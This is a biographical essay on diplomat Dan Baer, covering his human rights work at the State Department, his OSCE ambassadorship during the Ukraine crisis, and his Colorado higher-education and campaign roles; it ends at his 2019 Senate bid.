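# Dan Baer: from human rights diplomacy to the leadership of the Carnegie Endowment

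## Education, early work and the State Department's human rights bureau, to 2013

Daniel B. Baer is a former American diplomat who worked on human rights at the US State Department and then represented the United States at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a 57-state security body based in Vienna that decides by consensus. He later ran the department of higher education in Colorado, his home state, and became a senior leader of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that researches public policy and tries to inform policymakers.

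Most of the posts below appear in his official biography, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Dan Baer*.

- **2004–2007:** project leader, Boston Consulting Group
- **Before November 2009:** assistant professor, McDonough School of Business, Georgetown University; faculty fellow, Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard University
- **November 2009–September 2013:** deputy assistant secretary of state, Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL)
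- **September 2013–January 2017:** US ambassador to the OSCE
- **2017–2019:** diplomatic fellow, Josef Korbel School of International Studies, University of Denver
- **2018–2019:** executive director, Colorado Department of Higher Education
- **Since then:** senior vice president and director of the Europe Program, Carnegie Endowment; interim president in summer 2026

### Education and academic work

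Baer earned his bachelor's degree at Harvard in social studies and African American studies. He then earned a master's degree (MPhil) and a doctorate (DPhil) in international relations at Oxford on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study at British universities. He spent the next three years at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. He also taught strategy, economics, ethics and public policy to business students at Georgetown and held a Safra fellowship in ethics. He had never been a career diplomat and joined the State Department as a political appointee.

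His main academic article, *The ultimate sacrifice and the ethics of humanitarian intervention* (2010), came out ten months after he entered government. Humanitarian intervention means using military force in another country to protect the people who live there. Philosophers and lawyers had mostly asked whether states may or must intervene. Baer objected that they treated the state as the only actor, even though individual soldiers die. He disagreed with the political theorist Michael Walzer, who had written of Kosovo that "you" cannot kill unless "you" are prepared to die. Baer's argument centred on the fact that the leader who decides on war and the soldier who may be killed in it are different people.

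Baer argues that a liberal state has to respect each person's choice about when, and for what, to risk his or her life. He accepts that people have a duty to help strangers in extreme need, but he thinks this duty does not extend to dying violently. A state therefore may not conscript anyone for a humanitarian war and has to rely on volunteers. Someone who enlisted to defend the country has not agreed to die for foreigners, so recruits would have to accept humanitarian missions as one of the purposes of their service. Baer adds that consent is not enough, and that those who send volunteers should also care whether there are good reasons for the risk.

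Baer observes that in the Kosovo war of 1999, Western publics would pay for the NATO campaign but would not accept casualties. He holds that a government may compel its taxpayers to fund a rescue, even though it may not compel anyone to die in one. A force of willing "humanitarian soldiers" would therefore remove the excuse that the troops had signed up only for national defence.

Baer concedes in the article that his claim to the liberal position may fail if the legal philosopher Fernando Tesón is right. Tesón also claimed to speak for liberalism, but he reached a more permissive view of using soldiers. Baer also concedes that letting soldiers refuse particular missions would cause practical problems and invite opportunism. A larger uncertainty is how many people would enlist on such terms. If few did, the principle would rule out most interventions in practice, and Baer accepts that his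 argument may call for a more constrained politics of intervention.

### His place in the bureau

DRL is the State Department bureau for human rights, democracy and labour rights abroad. It writes reports on other governments, supports activists and presses rights issues in diplomacy. In *U.S.-Vietnam Bilateral Relations* (2013), his prepared statement to a House subcommittee, Baer described two of the bureau's regular reports, the annual *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* and the *Report on International Religious Freedom*, which it prepares with help from American embassies.

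An assistant secretary heads each bureau. Under that person, a deputy assistant secretary runs part of the bureau's work, testifying to Congress, briefing the press, leading delegations and negotiating texts. In 2012 the U.S. State Department listed Michael Posner as DRL's assistant secretary and Deborah Graze as his principal deputy. Baer ranked below them, at the same level as Kathleen Fitzpatrick and Thomas Melia. President Obama and Hillary Clinton, secretary of state until early 2013, set policy on the subjects Baer handled, so not all the credit or blame for it is his. The record of his own work is fullest on Internet freedom and Vietnam.

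### Internet freedom

In July 2011 the Helsinki Commission held a hearing on online censorship. The commission, formally the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, is a US body of legislators and officials that monitors human rights commitments in the OSCE region. The hearing transcript, *The Promises We Keep Online* (2011), lists Baer as the State Department's witness. His written statement, *Testimony of Daniel B. Baer* (2011), covered the region country by country.

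In Belarus, the plainest case, website owners had to register with the authorities and keep their sites on the government-controlled national domain, and Internet cafes had to record their customers' identities and what they looked at. On the day of the December 2010 presidential election, the authorities blocked Twitter and Facebook. The following summer, more than 216,000 people joined an online group calling for "revolution via the social networks". The page went down on July 3, and a replacement gained 20,000 members in two days. Baer also criticized Turkey, a NATO ally, which had blocked over 5,000 websites and planned a nationwide filter.

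In Azerbaijan, the government left YouTube and Facebook open, but officials appeared to have watched social media for the organisers of demonstrations. Courts then convicted two young activists, one of draft evasion and the other on drug charges that human rights groups considered spurious. Circumvention software, which gets users past a firewall, was of no use to activists there because there was no firewall. Baer therefore told the commission that "circumvention alone is not enough" and that activists also needed secure phones, safer ways to communicate and training in the risks they ran.

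The department had begun paying for such things before Baer arrived. Together with USAID, the US foreign aid agency, it had committed $50 million since 2008 and planned to reach $70 million by the end of 2011. At an online briefing for foreign journalists that December, published by the State Department, Baer confirmed the $70 million figure and said that the United States had trained more than 7,500 activists.

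Those numbers measure effort, not how many activists stayed out of prison or how much censorship the tools defeated. Baer himself spoke of a "cat-and-mouse game" with governments such as Iran and Syria. Outside assessments were more pessimistic. Daniel Calingaert of Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Daniel Calingaert* (2011) that Internet freedom was in steady decline worldwide. The programme was therefore at best slowing a trend, though the decline does not prove that the grants failed, because $70 million was small compared with the resources of several dozen states.

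Calingaert also blamed American and European companies, whose technology repressive governments were using to censor and monitor. The critics wanted a firmer remedy than the department did. The Congressional Research Service's *Promoting Global Internet Freedom* (2012) distinguishes between legislation and self-regulation by industry. It describes a bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, that would have banned some sales to "Internet-restricting countries" or made companies report them. The bill never became law. Baer told the Helsinki Commission that the department was working with the private sector "to define the steps" that governments and businesses should take, which was closer to self-regulation. This approach kept companies involved but left those that sold surveillance equipment with little to fear.

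Baer saw no need for new international rules on the Internet. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects expression through any medium and regardless of frontiers, and he thought this already covered the Internet. He also cited a precedent from the OSCE, whose members promised not to limit the means of reproducing documents after the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu restricted access to photocopiers. Baer presented email and social networks as the photocopier's successors.

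Baer opposed a global Internet regulator for the same reason. When a Qatari journalist asked at the December briefing what Washington was doing to create one, he answered that it was not trying to. He expected such a body to split the network, so that the same address would return different results in different countries. He preferred the existing arrangement, in which companies, civil society and governments settle problems together. He was less categorical about national media laws, telling a Macedonian reporter that no single model fits every country, but that rules written for newspapers and broadcasters, which have one publisher, work badly online.

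The United States proposed a declaration on fundamental freedoms in the digital age for the OSCE's meeting in Vilnius in December 2011. Western media reported that Russia had blocked it, but Russian diplomats said they would have signed if the text had included the principle of non-intervention in other countries' internal affairs, and that the Americans had refused. When a reporter from the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* raised this with Baer, he replied that he had not been in Vilnius but had helped develop the initiative. He did not deny the refusal. He said that language that looks harmless is often "code for unraveling prior agreements", and that some governments used the non-intervention principle to defend censorship and Internet shutdowns.

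OSCE members have accepted that how each of them keeps its human rights commitments is a legitimate concern of all the others, which helps explain his reasoning. A non-intervention clause in a text about the Internet would have given governments an argument that this principle did not apply online. The United States therefore had reason to prefer no declaration to a diluted one. But it ended up with no declaration, and because the OSCE works by consensus, Russia could repeat the manoeuvre whenever it liked.

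An Egyptian questioner at the same briefing asked the more awkward question of how Washington could champion free expression online while condemning WikiLeaks, which had published thousands of leaked American diplomatic cables. Baer answered that the cables had been stolen, that theft is different from expression, and that publishing them had put people in danger. The distinction between theft and expression works for whoever took the cables but less well for those who only published them, so the case against the publishers has to rest on the danger, which Baer mentioned only briefly.

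Baer was one of several people advancing a policy that Clinton personally championed. She gave the speeches that defined it, the third of them in The Hague on December 8, 2011. In *Freedom Online* (2011), Posner announced the 23-country meeting there, which brought governments together with technology companies and civil society groups. Baer attended and answered questions from the foreign press a week later. He contributed by testifying, defending the policy in public and working on the OSCE text. He was still promoting the policy in February 2013, when he told an OSCE conference in Vienna, in his *Statement at the Closing Plenary of the OSCE Internet 2013 Conference*, that Internet freedom was "a defining challenge of the 21st century".

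### The human rights dialogue with Vietnam

A human rights dialogue is a scheduled round of talks in which two governments raise complaints and individual cases. The United States held them with both China and Vietnam. Baer led the US delegation to the Vietnam talks in April 2013, according to an editorial by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He was not the lead figure on China. Posner briefed the press after an earlier round, according to VOA's *U.S.–China Human Rights Dialogue*, and Uzra Zeya, the bureau's acting head, said at her August 2013 press conference that she had led that summer's delegation.

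Washington had postponed the round of the human rights dialogue due in late 2012 out of frustration at Vietnam's record, the Associated Press reported in *US: Vietnam Backsliding On Human Rights*. Hanoi freed two prominent activists early in 2013, but courts had given dozens of others stiff sentences. Baer said before the trip that the United States would raise Internet freedom and labour conditions in negotiations on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a regional trade pact that Vietnam wanted to join. Trade gave Washington something to withhold, which a dialogue alone did not. On the eve of the talks, American lawmakers and campaigners urged the administration to push harder, according to Radio Free Asia's *Call to Press Vietnam at Human Rights Dialogue* (2013).

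The formal session took place in Hanoi on April 12. Baer also met lawyers, bloggers, religious leaders and prisoners' families, and saw the imprisoned Catholic priest Nguyen Van Ly. The authorities stopped him from meeting privately with two other activists, Nguyen Van Dai and Pham Hong Son, an action the U.S. Embassy Hanoi (2013) called troubling. *Vietnam, US Far Apart on Human Rights* (Brummitt and Pennington, 2013) describes elderly women blocking the road to a dissident's house so that an embassy car could not reach it. One activist said that security agents had taken him from his home and held him for five hours, according to Radio Free Asia's *Vietnamese Activist Held Over US Meeting* (2013).

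Vietnam's account mentioned none of this friction. On April 17, 2013, Foreign Ministry spokesman Luong Thanh Nghi described a frank exchange that covered rights in both countries, and said Vietnam had answered allegations that misrepresented it. The embassy announced that the two sides would continue "an intensive conversation" until the next round.

The delegation welcomed a longer period for public comment on Vietnam's draft constitution, and Baer said the authorities now had to review those comments fairly. But he told an audience in Washington that Vietnamese citizens "still do not enjoy" their universally recognised rights. In June he testified with Joseph Yun, the acting head of the department's East Asia bureau, at the House subcommittee hearing *U.S. Relations with Vietnam*, and said the administration was pressing Hanoi for reform.

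That summer Human Rights Watch (2013) criticized the parallel talks with China in terms that also apply here. It warned that without concrete benchmarks, and a check on progress at the next round, a dialogue risks becoming "a perfunctory diplomatic exercise". A promise of more talks is easy to keep, but it is hard to measure what it achieves. Still, the trip was more than a formality for the people Baer managed to see, and the lengths the authorities went to to keep two men away from him suggest that they took the meetings seriously. But he could not show that the talks had changed Vietnamese policy.

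### Leaving the bureau

When Obama nominated Baer as ambassador to the OSCE in June 2013, the advocacy group Human Rights First, in *Baer Nomination as Ambassador to OSCE Praised*, called him "a passionate and effective advocate" and said it had worked closely with him on a wide range of issues. Praise from an ally is weak evidence that he achieved results, but it shows that he had kept the trust of at least one group whose job was to pressure the State Department.

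In July, Baer described the four years to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in his *Statement of Daniel B. Baer* (2013). He said he was part of a team that helped shape the American response to new problems such as threats to Internet freedom, a modest claim that fits the record. He also told the senators that human rights could not be "nice to have, but not essential", because the stability of repressive states often proves illusory and there is no genuine security without respect for rights and the rule of law. The committee's *Nominations of the 113th Congress* (2014) records that Senator Christopher Murphy, who was in the chair and supported Baer, cautioned that putting the OSCE's ideals into action might now be harder than ever.

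## Ambassador to the OSCE, 2013–2017

Baer took up his post in Vienna in September 2013. Six months later Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, and the conflict between the two OSCE members dominated the rest of his term. Russia could veto the OSCE's response to its own violations, so the conflict also tested how much an ambassador there could do.

### How the OSCE works

The OSCE grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states on both sides of the Iron Curtain agreed on ten principles for their dealings with one another, covering borders and human rights. It now has 57 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and the Central Asian states. It has no troops and works mainly through talks, election observers and field offices.

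Ambassadors from all 57 states meet weekly in Vienna in the Permanent Council, which runs the organisation between the annual meetings of foreign ministers. The chair rotates; Switzerland held it in 2014 and Germany in 2016. According to the OSCE's overview *Permanent Council*, the council's decisions are politically binding on every member, meaning that governments have promised to keep them but no court enforces them.

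The OSCE defines consensus as the absence of any objection, so a single state can block a mission, a budget or an appointment. There are two exceptions. The members can act without the consent of a state that has committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations, as they did when they suspended Yugoslavia in July 1992. Ministers can also send two states in a dispute to conciliation without their consent, though they never have. The first exception was of little use against Russia in 2014 because it still requires every other member to agree, including Russia's ally Belarus.

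Baer led a mission that, according to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *About this Mission*, had more than thirty people, with staff from the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Helsinki Commission. They negotiated texts with the other delegations. The council meets behind closed doors, but the mission's *USOSCE Statements* made the American speeches public, so Baer was also addressing journalists and foreign governments. Officials in Washington set American policy on Ukraine. Baer's superior there was Victoria Nuland, the senior State Department official for Europe.

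### Creating the monitoring mission

In early December 2013 Baer walked among the protesters on the Maidan, Kyiv's central square, as he recalled in Frontline's *Daniel Baer* (2017), an interview for an American television documentary. The protesters opposed President Viktor Yanukovych, who had backed out of an agreement with the European Union at the last minute. Yanukovych fled to Russia in late February 2014, and Russian forces began taking over Crimea within days.

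In a speech released on March 3, Baer called for OSCE observers to go to Ukraine "immediately", according to the AFP report in Crooks and Liars' *US Wants OSCE Observers In Ukraine 'Immediately'* (2014). Nuland, who was in Vienna that day, said small advance teams would leave at once. Russia objected to anything larger.

Some steps needed no consensus. The Vienna Document, an OSCE agreement on military openness, lets a state invite foreign observers to dispel worries about military activity. Ukraine did so, and thirty states sent 56 unarmed personnel between March 5 and 20, according to *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (Neukirch, 2015), an account by an OSCE official. They never reached Crimea. Armed men turned them back three days in a row, the third time with warning shots, The Moscow Times reported in *OSCE Mission to Visit East Ukraine After Denied Crimea Access*.

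In his *Statement on Ukraine*, delivered at a special council meeting on March 7, 2014, Baer described monitors as "a politically neutral tool". They could check the two sides' differing accounts of events, and their presence might deter violence. He conceded that the most important talks were taking place at a higher level, but he thought ambassadors could work out practical options for their superiors. He suggested that the Russian ambassador, Andrei Kelin, tell reporters after the meeting that Russia supported access for the observers. He also warned that if a regional security organisation could not act in such a crisis, its members would start to question its future.

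Russia's foreign ministry answered Baer by name three days later. According to TASS's *Russia advises US to pay more attention to dangerous incidents in Ukraine* (2014), the ministry said he had addressed his request to the wrong party, because monitors in Crimea needed the agreement of the "legitimate Crimean authorities". It meant the local leadership that was preparing to break away from Ukraine. Accepting the condition would have meant recognising that leadership, so the dispute over access was also about whose territory Crimea was.

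On March 13, three days before Crimea's referendum on joining Russia, Baer told the council that a vote "at the barrel of a gun" could have no legal or moral effect. He urged every state to accept the draft mandate for a full monitoring mission. In the same speech, published as a second *Statement on Ukraine* (2014), he complained that someone had had the press removed from the room just before the OSCE's own media freedom representative spoke. He accepted that one state could object to cameras, but said the others had a right to know which state it was. A government risks little by objecting anonymously, and naming it could make it more reluctant to object.

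Russia held out for another week as several attempts at agreement failed, then gave way late on Friday, March 21, days after annexing Crimea. The decision created a Special Monitoring Mission of 100 civilians, expandable to 500, for a renewable six-month term. The mission was to report on security, establish the facts about incidents, monitor human rights, including those of minorities, and encourage local dialogue. The mandate covered the whole country but listed only Kyiv and nine other places for the first deployments. The text did not mention Crimea, as The Irish Times' *OSCE to send monitors to Ukraine for six months* noted.

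The states could agree on the mandate because it did not mention Crimea. Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Russia attached interpretative statements to the OSCE's *Permanent Council Decision No. 1117*, recording how they read the text they had accepted. Kelin told reporters that the mandate reflected "geopolitical realities" and that Crimea was now Russian, according to Naharnet's *OSCE to Send Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*. Baer said that Crimea was Ukraine and the monitors should therefore have access to it, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Liechtenstein (2014), in *OSCE to send Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, called the wording a compromise and not an acceptance of the annexation. The Swiss ambassador likewise said that the mandate left room for a later deployment in Crimea. In practice, Russia controlled the roads into the peninsula and kept the monitors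 out.

In Vilnius in 2011, the United States had preferred no declaration on Internet freedom to a diluted one. This time it accepted the ambiguous text, with good reason. Unlike a declaration, which consists only of its words, a mission can do useful work in Donetsk even if its mandate is unclear about Crimea.

Baer cannot take the main credit for Russia's change of mind. Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, spoke of "days and nights of strenuous effort" in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Steinmeier* (2014), and the Swiss chair ran the negotiations. In Good Authority's explainer *Five key questions — and answers — about the OSCE mission in Ukraine* (2014), a political scientist judged that Moscow had probably agreed as a concession to Germany, which was more reluctant than Washington to confront Russia. Baer pressed for the mission early and in public,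 helped keep a draft under discussion, and put the American interpretation of it on record.

On March 27, Baer opened his *Statement on Ongoing Violations of OSCE Commitments by Russia in Ukraine* (2014) by counting 27 days since Russia's military action began, and he insisted that the mandate extended to Crimea. By his April 10 speech, *Ongoing Violations of OSCE Principles and Commitments by the Russian Federation* (2014), the count had reached 41.

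### What the monitors could and could not do

An advance team was at work in Kyiv the morning after the vote, and monitors reached every listed location within a week, even though the OSCE had no approved budget for 2014. As Neukirch explains, the secretariat had spent three weeks preparing for a decision that might never come. It borrowed 32 staff from its headquarters and other field missions and bought every flak jacket in stock in Austria. Because of the rush, recruiters chose the first monitors from their CVs alone and gave them only two days of training.

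The mission was soon working in a war zone. On April 25 an armed group in the eastern city of Sloviansk seized a team of military inspectors who were in Ukraine under the Vienna Document. Monitors drove there almost daily until the inspectors were released on May 3. In late May armed groups captured eight of the mission's own monitors and held them for about a month. On July 17 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing all 298 people on board. Monitors reached the site the next day and helped forensic experts gain access to it.

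The Minsk agreements of September 2014, which were meant to end the fighting, gave the OSCE a harder job. It now had to monitor a ceasefire, the withdrawal of heavy weapons and the border with Russia, tasks normally given to soldiers. The monitors were unarmed and could not clear mines or rescue colleagues trapped by crossfire. Important delegations still wanted the mission to stay civilian, and OSCE officials generally believed that it could work in eastern Ukraine only because it was civilian. In December 2016, when Kyiv was interested in an armed police mission, Baer told Ukrinform that the monitors' mandate did not need changing yet (*Daniel Baer, U.S. Ambassador to the Organization for Security and Cooperation*, 2016).

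### Criticism of the mission

Russia complained that the monitors were exceeding their mandate. In October 2014 its foreign ministry objected to a report that covered alleged abuses against Crimean Tatars, according to RIA Novosti (2014). The monitors had heard the allegations at a press conference in Kyiv, where they were allowed to work, so the complaint was about the report's subject. In April 2015 Kelin repeated that the monitors could not work in Crimea, according to TASS's *OSCE mission has no mandate to work in Crimea*.

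Baer's Russian counterpart also accused the OSCE of ignoring human rights abuses by the government in Kyiv. In a December 2016 interview with the Atlantic Council's Ashish Kumar Sen, *Taking Stock of the Challenge Posed by Russia*, Baer called this "nonsense." He pointed to repeated visits by the media freedom representative and to work on police training and judicial reform. He said Ukraine's president had also admitted that press freedom needed work. These examples rebut the claim that the OSCE ignored Ukraine's conduct, but they do not show whether it was critical enough.

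Baer accepted that Ukrainian forces sometimes broke the ceasefire too, but argued that someone who fights back against a strangler is not equally guilty of breaking a promise not to fight. He also cited data from the monitors, who attributed most violations, and the more severe restrictions on their movement, to the Russian-backed side. He admitted that the data were incomplete, because the separatists blocked patrols and drones were jammed or shot down. If anything, those gaps would hide violations on the separatist side, so they do not weaken his conclusion much.

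In a collection by the OSCE Network (2022), the Ukrainian analyst Oleksiy Semeniy made the most serious charge, that the mission failed, and questioned a consensus rule that leaves few options against a state that violates basic principles. By late 2016 the monitors were recording the highest number of ceasefire violations since the previous summer. Russia had to agree to each renewal of their mandate, and its full-scale invasion in February 2022 led to the mission's closure (Crisis Group, 2022).

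Lehne (2015), writing for Carnegie, where Baer later worked, had been more favourable. He thought the OSCE had proved the most suitable framework for managing the crisis and preventing further escalation. The two judgements apply different tests. The mission did not end the war or deter the larger one, and an unarmed body of a few hundred people could hardly have done so. But it gave outsiders a daily record that neither army controlled, and it got people to places that others could not reach, such as the Flight 17 crash site.

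### Confidence-building measures for cyberspace

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or naming contact points, that lower the risk of a misunderstanding leading to conflict. The OSCE's older measures concern armies, and Baer had seen that they achieve little when a government does not want to reassure anyone. Washington first asked Moscow about its troops near the Ukrainian border on March 28, 2014. On April 7, in *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine* (2014), Baer was still asking what the troops were doing, how many there were and how long they would stay.

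In 2012 the members decided to draw up similar measures for cyberspace, where it is often hard to tell who has attacked whom, or whether an incident was an attack at all. They adopted eleven in December 2013 and five more on March 10, 2016, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. Baer had been in Vienna for less than three months when they adopted the first set. He chaired the working group that negotiated the second, according to the OSCE's announcement of those measures.

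One 2013 measure set up official contact points, so that a government that suspects an attack from another country's networks knows whom to call before it retaliates. States also agreed to consult one another to reduce misperception and possible military tension, as Digital Watch's *Decision No. 1202 OSCE confidence-building measures to reduce the risks of conflict* (2013) sets out. The more practical 2016 additions encouraged states to cooperate in protecting critical infrastructure and to report vulnerabilities in computer systems responsibly, according to CADE's *OSCE expand list of confidence-building measures*.

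Russia and Ukraine both joined the consensus in 2016, two years into their conflict. Steinmeier, then the OSCE's chair, presented this as proof that the organisation could build confidence even at times of great tension. Baer attributed the measures' value to their "practical focus" on problems that could affect any member. The measures were also voluntary and required nobody to admit to anything, which helped. They fitted the preference for cooperation over new rules that Baer had shown in his human rights job.

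The working group is the clearest example of an agreement that Baer helped to broker in Vienna. Its effect is harder to establish. In December 2022 the OSCE (2022) told a United Nations meeting that it was still working to put all sixteen measures into practice, and that this work continued to build trust. But the measures are voluntary, so a state planning a cyberattack can ignore them, just as Russia ignored questions about its troops.

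### His judgement of the OSCE

Baer gave Sen his fullest assessment of the OSCE a few weeks before he left office. He borrowed a joke from the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke, who had said that blaming the UN Security Council for its members' behaviour was like blaming a basketball arena for the home team's results. Baer likewise blamed particular states when OSCE members failed to agree.

But he criticized the consensus rule. He thought it suited the setting of common principles, because governments are more likely to respect rules they have accepted, but called it "a pretty lousy way of making administrative decisions". Russia held up the budget every year and blocked senior appointments, leaving posts empty. His distinction is sensible, but it does not solve the problem, because the members would need consensus to change the rule. The mandates of the field offices in Armenia, Tajikistan,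 Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan also lapsed on December 31, 2016 for lack of agreement, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary President concerned about diplomatic deadlock over OSCE field operations*.

When fourteen European foreign ministers proposed new arms control talks with Russia in 2016, Baer replied that Russia was not keeping its existing commitments and that all 57 OSCE states should first discuss what had gone wrong. He still wanted to talk to the Russians every week, although he thought they seldom negotiated in good faith. He argued that the rift could not keep growing forever and that the OSCE would be there to use when relations improved.

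Relations have since become far worse. After the 2022 invasion, EU and NATO members limited direct communication with Russia at the OSCE, whose decision-making bodies remained paralysed (Graef, 2025). Kögel and Simonet (2026), in *The OSCE Back to Square One?*, report that many now call the organisation's crisis terminal.

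## Colorado public office and the Carnegie Endowment, 2017–2026

Baer's ambassadorship ended with the Obama administration in January 2017, and he moved back to Colorado. Over the next three years he ran for the House of Representatives, headed the state's department of higher education, and then ran for the Senate. He withdrew from both races before the primary, each time after a better-known Democrat decided to run.

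### The 2017 campaign for Congress

In the summer of 2017, Baer entered the race for Colorado's 7th congressional district, in the suburbs of Denver. He had never run for office and said that Donald Trump's election had compelled him to. Ed Perlmutter, the Democratic incumbent, had planned to run for governor in 2018, but on July 11, 2017 he quit that race and said he would also leave Congress. Three state legislators also ran to succeed him. Baer reportedly raised $300,000 in his first two weeks.

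On August 21 Perlmutter changed his mind. Westword's *Ed Perlmutter Challengers Dropping Like Flies* reported that all three legislators had withdrawn by the next day, which left Baer as the only Democrat still running against him. Baer withdrew in early October. He had raised more than $365,000 since July, all of it from individuals. Westword's *Top Congressional Fundraiser Dan Baer Ponders Next Move After Exiting Race* reported that this was more than any other congressional candidate in Colorado, including incumbents, had raised in that period.

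In his withdrawal statement, quoted in Watermark's *Gay former U.S. ambassador drops congressional bid*, Baer said there would have been purpose in continuing but that "it was less clear that there was wisdom in doing so". He promised to send Perlmutter a cheque and knock on doors for him. He was franker with Westword, saying he had wanted to make "a joyful argument about the future" but would have had to take on a sitting Democrat to win. He also said he had not enjoyed fundraising, though it was the part of the campaign that had gone best. He had preferred listening to voters, partly by driving for the ride-hailing company Lyft and noting people's concerns in a journal.

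According to the Colorado Secretary of State's official results, Perlmutter had no opponent in the June 2018 primary. Baer's fundraising is therefore the only measure of his support, and it reflects donors more than voters.

By then he was teaching at the University of Denver's Josef Korbel School of International Studies, where he was still a diplomatic fellow in 2019, after leaving state government.

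### What the higher education department controls

In May 2018 Governor John Hickenlooper appointed Baer executive director of the Colorado Department of Higher Education, a cabinet post. Hickenlooper was about to leave office, and he said in a written statement that Baer would bring passion to "these last eight months". Baer started in June.

The department does not run the state's universities. Each has a governing board, and the governor appoints most of the members with the state senate's consent, according to a budget briefing by Colorado General Assembly staff. Voters elect the board of the largest system, the University of Colorado. A department official later told Chalkbeat (2022), an education news service, that the department was "not an authoritative body" and could not demand that colleges do anything.

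The department influences colleges mostly through money and targets. Each year it asks the legislature for their funding and divides the money among them by a formula. The largest part is a stipend the state pays for each credit hour a resident undergraduate takes. Most of the rest goes to colleges under contracts, and a 2014 law ties part of it to results such as degrees completed, students retained and low-income students enrolled. The department also manages state financial aid and works towards the goals in a statewide master plan.

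Baer inherited that plan, which his predecessor had presented in 2017. Its main goal was for 66% of Coloradans to hold a qualification beyond high school by 2025. In an interview that September, *Dan Baer shares his vision for the CDHE* (Coulter, 2018), Baer said the state was not on track. The share had risen from 53.5% in 2012 to 56.2% in 2018, less than half a percentage point a year. Reaching 66% on time would have required about 1.4 points a year, three times that pace.

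He also had little time and few powers to speed it up. Baer told Coulter that "top down" management was not popular in Colorado, and that he was concentrating on working with businesses, nonprofits and legislators, and on keeping the department's work going until the next governor took over. The programmes he described included a $2 million grant scheme, which the legislature had created earlier that year to relieve the shortage of teachers, especially in rural areas. He said it was too early to tell whether such efforts were working.

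The plan's second goal was to close the gaps between groups of students. The department had researched the 44% of Coloradans over 25 who had no qualification beyond high school, a group that included more than seven in ten Coloradans of colour and two in three veterans. When Georgetown University researchers published a report on the gap between Latino and white Coloradans, a subject chosen with the department's interests in mind, Baer told The EDU Ledger that "we know we must do better". On December 17 he presented the whole plan to legislators. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Presentation by Colorado Department of Higher Education* (2018), he told them that the share of students who needed remedial classes had dropped, and discussed falling enrolment in teacher training.

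### The request to hold tuition flat

The best-documented policy of Baer's term is the budget request *Investing in College Affordability and Outcomes*, which the Colorado Department of Higher Education submitted on November 1, 2018. The department asked for $120.9 million more from the state's general fund for the 2019–20 financial year, so that public colleges would not need to raise tuition for resident undergraduates.

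The argument rested on a shift in college costs from the state to students and their families. In 2000–01 the state had covered 68% of the cost and students and their families 32%. By 2018–19 the state's share was 36%. Average tuition at four-year institutions had risen 48.4% in seven years, from $5,902 to $8,758, while median family income had grown 33.5%. Tuition increases ranged from 31.7% at the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus to 74.3% at Fort Lewis College.

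The department broke the request down as follows:

- **$75.0 million** to replace the money that colleges would otherwise have raised through higher tuition
- **$18.8 million** for inflation and employees' health insurance
- **$3.9 million** for local district colleges and technical colleges
- **$23.0 million** for student financial aid, which state law requires to grow in step with college funding
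- **$0.2 million** for stipends at private colleges

This amounted to an increase of about 12.9%. The previous year's increase, which the department had called substantial, was $75.7 million.

Baer left before the request was settled. The Associated Press (2018) reported in December that Jared Polis, who had won the governorship in November, had chosen Angie Paccione to run the department. Baer still argued for the request before the legislature's Joint Budget Committee in the second week of January 2019. He told members that Colorado's economy had grown by importing skilled workers and could not rely on that indefinitely.

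Janine Davidson, president of Metropolitan State University of Denver, cited his testimony with approval when she addressed the same committee that week, but she also made the most specific objection to his plan. In MSU Denver's *President Janine Davidson's Remarks to the Joint Budget Committee*, she said that state money made up only a quarter of her university's operating budget. A 13% rise in state funding would therefore increase the whole budget by about 3%, which would not cover the costs she had to meet. Without more money, she said, she would have to raise tuition, although the university's was the lowest in the state.

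Percentage increases of this kind favour institutions that already receive more. The department had also used the previous year's formula to divide the money. Davidson's university received 12.4%, slightly less than the average, even though almost half of its students were the first in their families to attend college. Davidson wanted the formula to give more weight to first-generation and low-income students.

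The legislature funded the plan almost exactly as the department had requested. The 2019–20 budget gave colleges $97.7 million more and student aid $23 million more, and required colleges to keep tuition flat for resident undergraduates, according to *Budget, health care dominate legislative session* in CU Connections, the University of Colorado's staff newsletter. Lawmakers also ordered a review of the formula by November 2019 and every five years after that.

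Most students avoided a significant increase. According to figures from the University of Colorado (2019), tuition and fees rose by 0.59% at Colorado State University and by 18.67% at Metropolitan State, and did not rise at Adams State University. The increase at Metropolitan State is consistent with the earlier claim by its president, Davidson, that the sums would not work, but it does not prove Davidson right, because the figures combine tuition with fees and do not identify a cause.

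Two governors and the legislature share the credit with Baer. Hickenlooper put the increase in his budget, Polis kept it in his, and lawmakers voted for it in a year when the state's economy was strong. Baer led the department that designed the request, and he argued for it both in office and after leaving. In a March 2019 opinion article for The Colorado Sun, he called it "the largest increase in generations" but pointed out that state funding would still be almost $400 million below its 2000 level, after adjusting for inflation and population growth.

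In the article, Baer also argued that the state should build "more pipes" instead of pushing more people through the existing one, with community colleges as the foundation and more apprenticeships and short courses. He cited "morals and math" as grounds for closing the gaps between groups, because the gaps were wrong and employers could not fill their jobs without the people who were missing out. He wrote that education after high school was "no longer a nice-to-have", almost the same phrase he had used about human rights before the Senate in 2013.

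### The 2019 Senate campaign

Baer entered the Democratic primary for the US Senate in April 2019, hoping to unseat Republican Cory Gardner in the November 2020 election. The Colorado Sun (2019) noted that he was less well known than several of his rivals. He would have been the first openly gay man in the Senate.

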